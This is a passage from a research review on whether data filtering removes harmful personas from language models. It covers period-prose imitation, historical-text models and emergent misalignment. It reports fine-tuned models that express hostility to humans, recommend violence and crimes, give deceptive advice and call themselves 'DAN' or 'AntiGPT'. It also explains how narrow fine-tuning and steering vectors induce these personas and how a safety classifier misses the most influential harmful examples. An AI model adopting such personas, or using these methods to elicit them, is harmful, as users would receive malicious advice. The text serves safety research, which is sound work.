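Deceit may be difficult to write. A deceitful character has to say one thing while working towards another for a whole scene, whereas a violent, impulsive one mostly has to act violently. Francis Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*, was among the villains with the lowest penalties. Villains may also be scarce in the training text. Yi and colleagues drew their characters from 54,591 portrayals, only 2.6% of which were of villains. The language models that did the scoring may also misjudge villains.

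Running the benchmark on a base model and on the assistant made from it would help distinguish between these explanations. For now, a filtered model playing a villain unconvincingly is weak evidence that the filter worked, because unfiltered assistants play villains badly too.

### Prose from 1913

Historians can apply a stricter test of fidelity because they can compare the imitation with the real author's writing. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) examined whether a modern model can write like someone from the early twentieth century. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. They tried prompts with one example of period prose and prompts with 20.

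To score the results, they trained a small model on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate when a passage was published. They compared the estimated dates of the continuations with those of genuine passages using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more.

| Model | Preparation | Divergence from genuine prose |
|---|---|---|
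| GPT-4o | 1 example in the prompt | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o | 20 examples in the prompt | 0.350 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuning on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |
| GPT-1914 | Pretraining only on books from 1880–1914 | 0.006 |

The estimated dates of GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first century, and 20 examples did no better than one. This is surprising if prompts work by reweighting, because GPT-4o was almost certainly trained on many books from the period, and 20 paragraphs of period prose should be enough to show what kind of author is writing. Assistant training may have given the model a default style that examples cannot change, but Underwood and colleagues did not test a base model, so this is a guess. Whatever the cause, a prompt can fail to make a model write like a kind of author who is well represented in its training data.

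Fine-tuning the weaker of the two OpenAI models removed nearly all of the difference in style. But Underwood and colleagues point out that a date estimate probably relies on coarse features of style, so they also tested the content. They picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another was about beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus rather than on diet. In a third, from 1913, the writer imagined a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without air.

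They wrote a question to go with each passage and fine-tuned five copies of GPT-4o-mini, each on a different four-fifths of the questions and passages, so that every question could go to a copy that had not seen its answer. Three experts judged whether the answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48.3% of answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64.2% from GPT-4o and 80.0% from the fine-tuned copies. The scores for the two ordinary models are probably too high, because the experts did not penalise giveaways such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914. The experts found the task hard and agreed with one another only 79.4% of the time. They never rated the genuine passages, so it is impossible to tell how close 80% is to the score that real prose would get.

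A second test supplied the missing comparison by showing new experts four unlabelled answers to each question and asking them to pick the one genuine answer. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Source of the answer | Share of experts' choices |
|---|---|
| Genuine passage, 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

The experts chose the genuine passage nearly twice as often as the fine-tuned model's answer. They would have chosen the two about equally often if they could not tell them apart. Fine-tuning therefore recovered the style almost completely, but not everything that experts recognise as belonging to the period.

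Making GPT-4o write like someone from 1913 is the opposite problem from restoring the filtered trickster. A prompt cannot remove what GPT-4o learned from text written after 1913, but it can supply at least some of what a filtered model is missing. Underwood and colleagues also tested only simple prompts, on models that are now several generations old, and they call their work an initial assessment. Better prompts or newer models might narrow the gap.

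They tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation of the period may require pretraining on its prose. Training GPT-1914 this way, on 26.5 billion tokens, would have cost about $1,440 on rented computers, compared with $29.50 for the fine-tuning on about 200 passages. The model has only 774 million weights, and it was better at matching the period's style than at making sense. Continuing a passage about photography, it wrote that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

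## Fine-tuning experiments and internal measurements on models with nothing removed

Fine-tuning gave GPT-4o-mini a period style that prompts had not given GPT-4o. It can also change a model's disposition, often far beyond the behaviour in the training examples. These models too had nothing removed, so the results cover only the unfiltered half of a matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models. Some researchers also looked inside the network, which gives a better idea of where a harmful persona comes from.

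### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Betley had fine-tuned a model on insecure code for an unrelated experiment and asked it about its alignment, and it answered that it was misaligned. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model expressed hostility to humans, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice in conversations unrelated to code.

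Beckmann and Butlin put the rate of such answers at 50%, against 0% for a model fine-tuned on secure code. These rates are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the model, the questions and the strictness of the grader. The effect does not require a very large model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time.

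The harm from training a model on insecure code depends on the code's context. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for teaching. Unlike a security flaw the user asked for, an unexplained one suggests something about the character of whoever wrote it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that the altered models can still refuse a direct harmful request, which distinguishes them from jailbroken models.

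Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers from any of the fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. These suggestions show the trickster's disposition but not his skill, since naming such crimes takes no expertise.

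Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, to test whether fine-tuning merely removes safety training and exposes whatever lay underneath. Before fine-tuning, this model scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of bad behaviour in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model had, so the loss of refusal training cannot be the whole cause of the misalignment.

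The helpful-only model had still learned to be an assistant, and fine-tuning may erode that too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones also did, to a lesser extent. Wang and colleagues also saw some misalignment after fine-tuning on harmless human text, mostly when the model had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Good chemistry answers give a model little reason to infer that it should act like a villain, so part of the effect in these cases probably comes from damage to what the model learned about being an assistant.

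Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning does more than return a model to its pretrained state. If that were all it did, the misaligned model should do badly on the same questions as the base model. But the average correlation between the two models' results on individual questions was about 0.30, on one set of 320 questions and another of 1,414, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation between questions. Different fine-tuning datasets also produced different patterns of bad answers from the same starting model, which would not happen if the starting model alone determined the outcome.

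Wang and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. They gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini higher scores for wrong answers in four fields. In many of the runs it became broadly misaligned, and the helpful-only version became more so than the ordinary one. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the scores alone seem unlikely to have taught the model a detailed new character. The researchers suggest the training drew on a representation the model already had. Some of the model's written reasoning supports this. Before the training, o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while afterwards it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona, or as "AntiGPT" or "DAN", names people use in jailbreak prompts.

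### Finding the persona inside the model

A model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers, called its activations. Wang and colleagues analysed these lists with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each list as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the text that activates it most strongly gives a clue to its meaning. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining text, which gave a dictionary of 2.1 million features.

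The researchers then selected the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to its activations while it wrote. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment in the original GPT-4o without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. Subtracting the same features from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

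The researchers call the strongest of these features the toxic persona feature. In a public collection of web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in a collection of chats it was active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Several of the other features were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It rose when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

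Brief fine-tuning can easily reverse most of this misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level, and the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

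When 120 examples can replace one disposition with another, the two were probably close to begin with. If a filtered model needed a similar number of examples to start behaving like the trickster, that would suggest the filter had left most of his disposition in place.

The autoencoder study is limited in what it can show about a persona's origins because its dictionary came from pretraining text. A persona that fine-tuning had created from nothing would have no entry of its own and would appear as a mixture of existing features. Marks and colleagues also worry that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones and so get more attention. They cite studies that found features specific to models after assistant training, often related to refusal, though in one case these made up less than 1% of the total.

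In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such features in the training text. They found features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas in four open models, and steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful action.

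A filter that removed only real tricksters' letters would leave these stories, and perhaps much of the persona, in place. But a connection between a document and a feature does not show that the model would lack the feature without the document. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain a model on text without the stories, as others have done to see how toxic text shapes a toxicity feature.

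### A persona from harmless facts

Fine-tuning can bring out a persona even when nothing in the dataset is harmful. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, gives several examples. In one, which Marks and colleagues describe, the researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. In another, they trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from the second film of the series. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the murderous Terminator from that film.

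The researchers fine-tuned a model on facts about Adolf Hitler that were each harmless on their own, and the model adopted his persona. Beckmann and Butlin class the result as emergent misalignment.

For example, the training answers might mention a childhood in Austria, a love of Wagner's operas and a vegetarian diet. Each fact fits many people. But if each fact fitted one person in ten and the facts were unrelated, ten of them would fit only one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. Together the facts identify Adolf Hitler, but only to a reader who has already seen them attached to his name. His political views and cruelty don't appear in the fine-tuning data, so they have to come from the biographies and histories in the pretraining data.

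A model that had read nothing about Hitler would have no reason to connect a love of opera or a particular diet with mass murder. It would presumably learn ten unconnected facts about its own character and answer political questions as before. This makes the method a good test of what a filter missed, because any harmful behaviour must come from outside the fine-tuning examples.

However, filtering out Hitler's speeches and books would leave thousands of biographies that contain the same facts and describe the same views. A developer who wanted to block this route would have to remove most of the historical writing about him too. The method is also better suited to individuals than to kinds of author. Tricksters, for example, have no birthplace or favourite composer in common, although facts about one notorious trickster might be enough to bring back traits that many share.

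Other experiments confirm that descriptions of characters can affect the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits appeared in the assistant. In one set of stories, helpful and friendly characters talked about crows in response to a trigger, and the assistant acquired the same habit. None of the stories said what sort of character the assistant was. The paper interprets this as evidence that models use overlapping representations for human characters and the assistant.

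A model that plays Hitler or a fictional villain may have adopted only the surface of the character. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a role, which is fairly shallow, from a persona, which changes behaviour across almost every context. In one study they cite, convincing historical roles left the model's internal representations of truth and falsehood largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed them more broadly. In another case they cite, an assistant playing the Harry Potter villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but an assistant in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not refuse them.

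### When persona vectors form

A persona vector is also a direction in the model's activations, but researchers choose the trait first and then look for the direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to base models, which do not reliably follow instructions. To get a vector for "evil", they described a person called Alex who acts with intent to cause harm, put him in a situation such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and had the model continue the text. They repeated this with Alex described as harmless. Combining 20 situations with five wordings gave 100 continuations for each trait.

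A second language model graded every continuation from 0 to 100 for how well it expressed the trait and whether it made sense, and the researchers discarded those that failed either test. They then averaged the activations over the remaining text and subtracted one average from the other:

v = (average activation, evil Alex) − (average activation, harmless Alex)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of text have in common, such as the subject of wallets, and leaves the difference between the two characters. To steer a model, they add the vector to its activations h at one layer of the network:

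h ← h + c × μ × v/|v|

Here v/|v| is the vector scaled to length one, μ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and c is the strength of the push as a fraction of μ. Scaling by μ makes comparisons fair between models whose activations differ in size.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this to 17 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The effect of the "evil" vector reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that evil is a simple trait and very common online, and that humour requires a better command of language. The traits may have formed earlier than these results show, since the method cannot find a vector until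 the model writes coherent text. They found the same general pattern in another model, Apertus-8B.

Adding even the earliest vectors to the finished assistant also made it express the trait more strongly, although their similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Assistant training made the model less responsive to some vectors without removing the directions. Training on example conversations weakened only the response to the impoliteness vector. The responses to the evil and sycophancy vectors fell later, when developers trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones.

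This timing suggests that a model could learn a simple harmful trait from a small part of its training data, so a filter that leaks may not prevent it. If harmful text made up the same share of OLMo's data as of Minder and colleagues' (5.5%), the first 12 billion tokens would have contained about 660 million harmful ones. In Minder and colleagues' data, 1% leakage would have left 276 million harmful tokens, about 40% as many. This comparison is very rough because the two collections differ, the leaked text would be spread thinly over a much longer training run, and nobody knows how much of the "evil" direction came from text that a harm filter would have removed.

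A trickster persona requires more than a tendency to be evil. The "evil" vector makes a model recommend keeping the cash from a lost wallet, which takes no knowledge or planning. Humour develops slowly, which suggests that a persona that depends on timing and reading another person's reactions would take much longer to form, and a few leaked letters might not be enough. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not test such a persona.

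The vectors are relevant to emergent misalignment because narrow fine-tuning appears to move the model along directions that already exist. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a set of persona directions before any fine-tuning on bad examples, then intervened on them, with random directions as a control. The paper argues that these directions cause the misalignment rather than merely describe it afterwards. "Pre-existing" here means only that the directions were present before the harmful fine-tuning, and they may still depend on particular pretraining text.

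### Which examples cause the change

When choosing examples to restore a persona by fine-tuning, some are far more effective than others. Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a research group, fine-tuned a version of OLMo-3-7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then estimated each example's influence by comparing, roughly, the example's change to the model's weights with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. An example scored high if the two changes pointed the same way. To check the scores, they removed some of the examples and retrained the model, repeating each test with 12 random variations.

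| Which 20% of the examples they removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| A random selection | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | About 45% |
| Least harmful, according to the same classifier | About 47% |

Removing bad advice could therefore make the model worse if the remaining advice was more influential. The safety classifier, WildGuard, could tell good advice from bad almost perfectly, but in this test it was poor at identifying which bad advice influenced the model more. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could not rely on such a classifier to find the most dangerous examples.

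Training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set, though training on 1%, or 59 examples, had little effect. A 5% subset chosen to increase misalignment gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and one chosen to reduce it gave about 20%. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the total amount of training constant, the most influential 1% recovered most of the effect.

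Some of this difference probably reflects how well the model learned the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential 20% gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate at which a persona appears on the training topic often predicts its rate on other topics. The slope of this relationship depended on which layers of the network the researchers trained, and unsafe personas spread more when training changed only the earlier layers.

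The most influential examples also differed between models. Paulo and colleagues tested models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, and the scores worked best on the model that had produced them. If someone testing a matched pair picks the 300 letters that work best on the unfiltered model, those letters may be a poor choice for the filtered one, which would make the filter look more effective than it is. A fairer test would choose the best letters for each model separately, or use a dataset large enough that the choice hardly matters.

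### Selecting a persona or combining traits

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is one explanation for all these results. In its formal version, pretraining teaches the model a probability distribution over personas, and each later training example updates that distribution, much as a prompt does in the mixture account. For instance, a training example with an unexplained security flaw makes a malicious, rebellious or sarcastic author more likely relative to a competent and honest one. The assistant's later behaviour depends largely on which personas remain likely.

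Marks and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can teach new abilities, such as the format in which an assistant calls outside tools, as well as select among personas. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. One study they cite found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but another found that small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. It is therefore unclear whether fine-tuning could restore the trickster's skill once his knowledge was gone.

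In a public discussion of the model, a commenter objected that it could have explained the opposite result equally well. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the model would also have fitted if fine-tuning on insecure code had produced a well-meaning but careless assistant. A member of Marks's team replied that the training examples contain flaws inserted for no apparent reason, which careless programmers rarely do. The commenter countered that real programmers often make such mistakes, but admitted that the archaic bird names were harder to explain away.

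Suppose that only one in a thousand people who write insecure code is malicious. With 6,000 examples, malice becomes the more likely explanation if each example is just 0.12% more likely to come from a malicious writer than from a careless one, because the small advantages multiply. If each example is slightly more likely to come from a careless writer, carelessness remains by far the more likely explanation. The prediction therefore depends on a tiny difference that nobody measured before the experiment. The calculation also predicts that one explanation should become almost certain, whereas real models often give a mixture of good and bad answers. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it too strong to treat fine-tuning as nothing more than this kind of updating.

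*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points to another gap in the selection model, which does not predict how coherent the new persona will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its personas apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while preserving that ability, to see whether the assistant still turns bad.

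The rival view applies the recombination account to fine-tuning too, so fine-tuning could produce combinations of traits that no author in the training data had. Beckmann and Butlin describe the best evidence for a shared space of traits. Researchers prompted three open models to play 275 characters, from analysts to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. They looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. Accounting for 70% of the variation took four directions in one model, eight in another and 19 in the third. If a few general directions can describe most characters, removing one character's writing from the training data might leave every direction intact, along with the position that character occupied.

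Experiments on adding traits together support this view. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each of the five standard personality scales, and combined them by simple arithmetic. Even "evil" may be a compound, since Marks and colleagues report that its vector breaks down into smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Wang and colleagues found that each bad dataset raised a different mixture of features, and that no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

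But what makes the trickster effective could lie in the other 30% of the variation. Beckmann and Butlin also suggest that the space contains a few stable regions that models tend to settle into, including the assistant and an "evil" persona. Their evidence is that fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on reckless sports advice moves models in nearly the same direction. If the regions are real, a model pushed towards an unusual combination of traits might end up in the nearest familiar persona instead. Their evidence for the regions is partial, and they do not discuss filtered training data.

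Extending the two views to a filtered model gives different predictions:

| Test on the filtered model | If fine-tuning selects a persona | If fine-tuning combines traits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on a few hundred of the trickster's letters | It adopts the nearest surviving persona, such as a villain from a novel | It comes close to the real trickster |
| Compare the number of letters needed for a close match | Far more than the unfiltered model needs | About the same as the unfiltered model needs |
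| Add vectors for charm, greed and deceit | It behaves like some familiar character with those traits | It behaves like the trickster, even where no familiar character would |

Marks and colleagues advise developers to add stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training data, particularly where a good AI would differ from any character in existing books. This advice fits the selection column. By the same reasoning, it should be hard to fine-tune a model into a trickster that never appeared in its training data.

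The studies described here cannot show which of the two views is correct, because every model had already been trained on text about villains, liars and manipulators. Fine-tuning that makes such a model malicious may select a complete villain or assemble one from deceit, cruelty and sarcasm, and the answers would look much the same either way. The internal measurements also fail to distinguish between the views. A single "evil" direction could represent a whole character or one trait that many characters share, and its early appearance in pretraining is consistent with both. Even if the fine-tuned model perfectly matched a known villain, the result would be ambiguous, because the training data described that villain as well as all his traits.

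Deciding between them requires a model that has read about the traits but not about the persona that combines them. As with prompts, the tester should look for behaviour that the examples do not show. The behaviour should also be something the separate traits do not imply, such as the trickster's habit of waiting for the victim to offer money first. If the filtered model showed that habit, the tester should first check for leakage.

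## Models that never saw modern text or paintings

A few research teams have trained models on data that lacks an entire kind of author. Some trained language models only on old books and newspapers, to exclude bloggers and computer programmers. Another trained an image generator only on photographs, to exclude paintings. These models come close to a clean test of whether a prompt or fine-tuning can supply a missing author, although the missing material is harmless. A date limit also removes much more than a filter for tricksters would. A model trained on text up to 1930 lacks both the programmer's habits and any concept of a digital computer, whereas filtering out the trickster's letters would still leave text about banks, postage and greed.

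### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computation, on modern web pages.

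To find out whether old-text models could learn to program from examples, the researchers tested a series of such pairs on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a brief description in English, and the model has to write the code. The prompt also included several randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

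The old-text models solved far fewer problems than their counterparts trained on web data that included code, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a function in the prompt.

One of the solved problems involves a cipher. The prompt shows a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "mjqqt". The function turns each letter into a number from 0 to 25, adds 5, takes the remainder after division by 26 so that letters moved past z continue from a, and turns the result back into a letter. The prompt then gives the name and description of a second function, which has to decode the message. Talkie repeated the encoding line but changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign. This is correct, since m is number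 12, and 12 minus 5 is 7, the number for h.

Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. The model could also have copied the nearest line and varied it at random. A model that makes the right change in only 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A third possibility is recombination, in which talkie learned from old books that subtraction undoes addition and that deciphering undoes enciphering, and took only the notation from the prompt.

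The failed attempts would help distinguish these explanations. If talkie replaced the plus sign with a minus sign far more often than it replaced 26 with 25, random variation would be an unlikely explanation. Another test would be a cipher that multiplies each letter's number by 5 instead of adding 5. The decoder would then have to multiply by 21, so changing a sign would not work.

Whichever explanation is right, one-line programs and small edits suggest a limit. A programmer has to break a problem into steps that no example contains, and none of the solutions required much of that. A model that learned from the trickster's letters in this way could adapt one to a new victim, but might be unable to answer an awkward question from that victim.

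The missing authors explain only part of the gap between talkie and its twin. Old text has to be transcribed from scanned pages, and transcription errors slow learning. With the same computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The team also cautions in its talkie-lm software notes that the two collections differ in subject matter as well as date. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge tests.

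A larger model might do better at Python. In April 2026 the team was training one at about the level of GPT-3 and planned to release it that summer. The team also estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, *Chronologic* (2026), which compared how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-weight version. That version's base model scored 32.6 on a measure called "human authenticity", compared with 27.4 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 24.0 for Kimi K3, two much stronger modern models.

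### What got past the date limits

Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a classifier for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and listed three of his New Deal laws, though it put two of them in the wrong year. It also gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

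If the training data included text from after 1945, it may also have included a little computer code. Leaked code could only have raised talkie's Python score, so the low score is still good evidence that a few examples do not teach a 1930 model to program. The few successes are weaker evidence that a model can learn something wholly new from a prompt, because the training data may have contained something similar.

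Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced two leaks in their historical model, TypewriterLM, to likely sources. The model knew that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, a fact that appeared in a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version could explain the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appeared in a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789. The catalogue date for such series can be the year of the first volume, so the filter accepted volumes from long after the cutoff. In the same way, a scientific journal founded in 1880 could bring in its 1985 volume and any programs printed there.

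To estimate how much had leaked, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events. Another model judged whether each answer added anything correct to the description in the question. The assistant version of TypewriterLM that did best under a stricter standard passed for 20.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.6% of those after it. Talkie's assistant version passed for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it.

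The second figure in each pair is low partly because the models recall little of their training text. If leaked events were as easy to recall as the others, the leaked text would have covered about 3% of later events for TypewriterLM and 1.7% for talkie. The real shares could be higher, since a leaked event probably appeared only once or twice in the training text, or lower, since some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Luo and colleagues also point out that leaked social values are harder to detect than leaked facts. This is a serious gap in a test for personas, because they consist largely of values.

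A few later facts in the training data do not give a model a modern outlook. In the conversations in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie predicted that a second world war was unlikely because the nations had had enough of fighting. The prediction apparently did not draw on the facts about the war that had leaked into talkie's training data.

### How the 1913 model handles later events

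TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Luo and colleagues measured how well it predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, which run up to 2025. They scored the description and year of each event in bits per byte:

surprise = −ln p(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A byte is one character of ordinary English text, and a higher score means that the model found the text less likely. The table gives the averages for the historical models, using base versions where the researchers tested them:

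| Model | Cutoff | Surprise before cutoff | Surprise after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |

At TypewriterLM's average rates, a 60-character description of an event takes about 74 bits if the event came before the model's cutoff and 96 bits if it came after, which makes the later description about 4.6 million times less probable. TypewriterLM predicted events after its cutoff as well as talkie, a model nearly twice its size, did after its own, and better than the three smaller models did. However, TypewriterLM's later events include those of 1914 to 1930, which resemble the world described in its training text, while talkie's begin in 1931.

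A model can have a small ratio without foresight if it has too little knowledge of the past to set later events apart. This applies to TimeCapsuleLLM, which has the smallest ratio but could not give both the correct year and another correct detail for any event.

None of this tests whether the model could write as a modern person. Luo and colleagues suggest using prompts to see how historical models react to "future" events, but they leave that to later work. Their closest experiment tested how well the models understood modern wording. It used HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept only scenes on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude rewrite some of them in the prose of around 1800.

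TypewriterLM scored 36.2% on the timeless scenes and 40.0% on the rewritten ones. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Unfamiliar wording alone can therefore lower a model's score by several points. If a historical model failed to continue a modern blog post convincingly, the tester would need to check whether the model had understood the post.

### Modern training for old models

Turning talkie into a chat assistant exposed it to some modern conventions. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then had it answer various artificial requests and trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher. After this stage, a smaller version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists common on modern websites.

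At this stage Claude judged the answers but did not write them, so talkie had no modern answers to copy. Old cookbooks and manuals contain plenty of lists, and Claude's preferences may have just led talkie to write them more often. This is a passing remark about one model, with no measurements to support it, but it shows how a modern style could emerge from elements already in old text.

Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such changes by limiting every answer in their fine-tuning data to words from a passage published before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

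Another developer, who publishes as ricdomolm, deliberately trained talkie on modern material, fine-tuning the base model on 100,000 records of AI agents repairing software to make *talkie-1930-coder*. It solved an average of 20 out of 446 real software problems (4.48%). After the same fine-tuning, the web-trained twin solved about 26 (5.75%). The scores varied between runs by 0.69 and 1.04 percentage points, so the true difference could be very small.

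If talkie would have scored zero without this training, the training recovered 78% of its twin's score. But 100,000 records are far too many to count as brief fine-tuning, and talkie may have learned most of the skill from them. Training a network from scratch on the same records would show how much the old books contributed. Both scores are also very low, which leaves little room for a difference between the models. The figures come from a model description, with no accompanying paper.

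### An image generator without paintings

Fine-tuning with a few dozen examples or fewer has worked for artistic style. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on photographs, then taught it to imitate individual painters. The generator turns random noise into a picture in small steps, guided by a caption.

The researchers began with a large collection of captioned photographs and removed art in two stages. The first dropped the 4.7% of pictures whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism". The second used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to drop another 16.7% that resembled art. This left 9.11 million pictures.

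One of the researchers then checked a random sample of 10,000 images from the filtered collection and found 71 that contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. A sample of the same size from before filtering had contained 315. None of the 71 was a painting, but the whole collection could still contain about 2,700 paintings even though the sample had none.

The part of the generator that processes captions had been trained only on text. It may have learned what people write about Vincent van Gogh, but it had never connected those words with a picture. In that respect, the generator resembles a model trained on court reports about the trickster but on none of his letters.

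Ren and colleagues chose 17 artists and collected between 9 and 50 paintings by each, or 22 on average. For each artist they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to minimise

L = L_S + 50 × L_C

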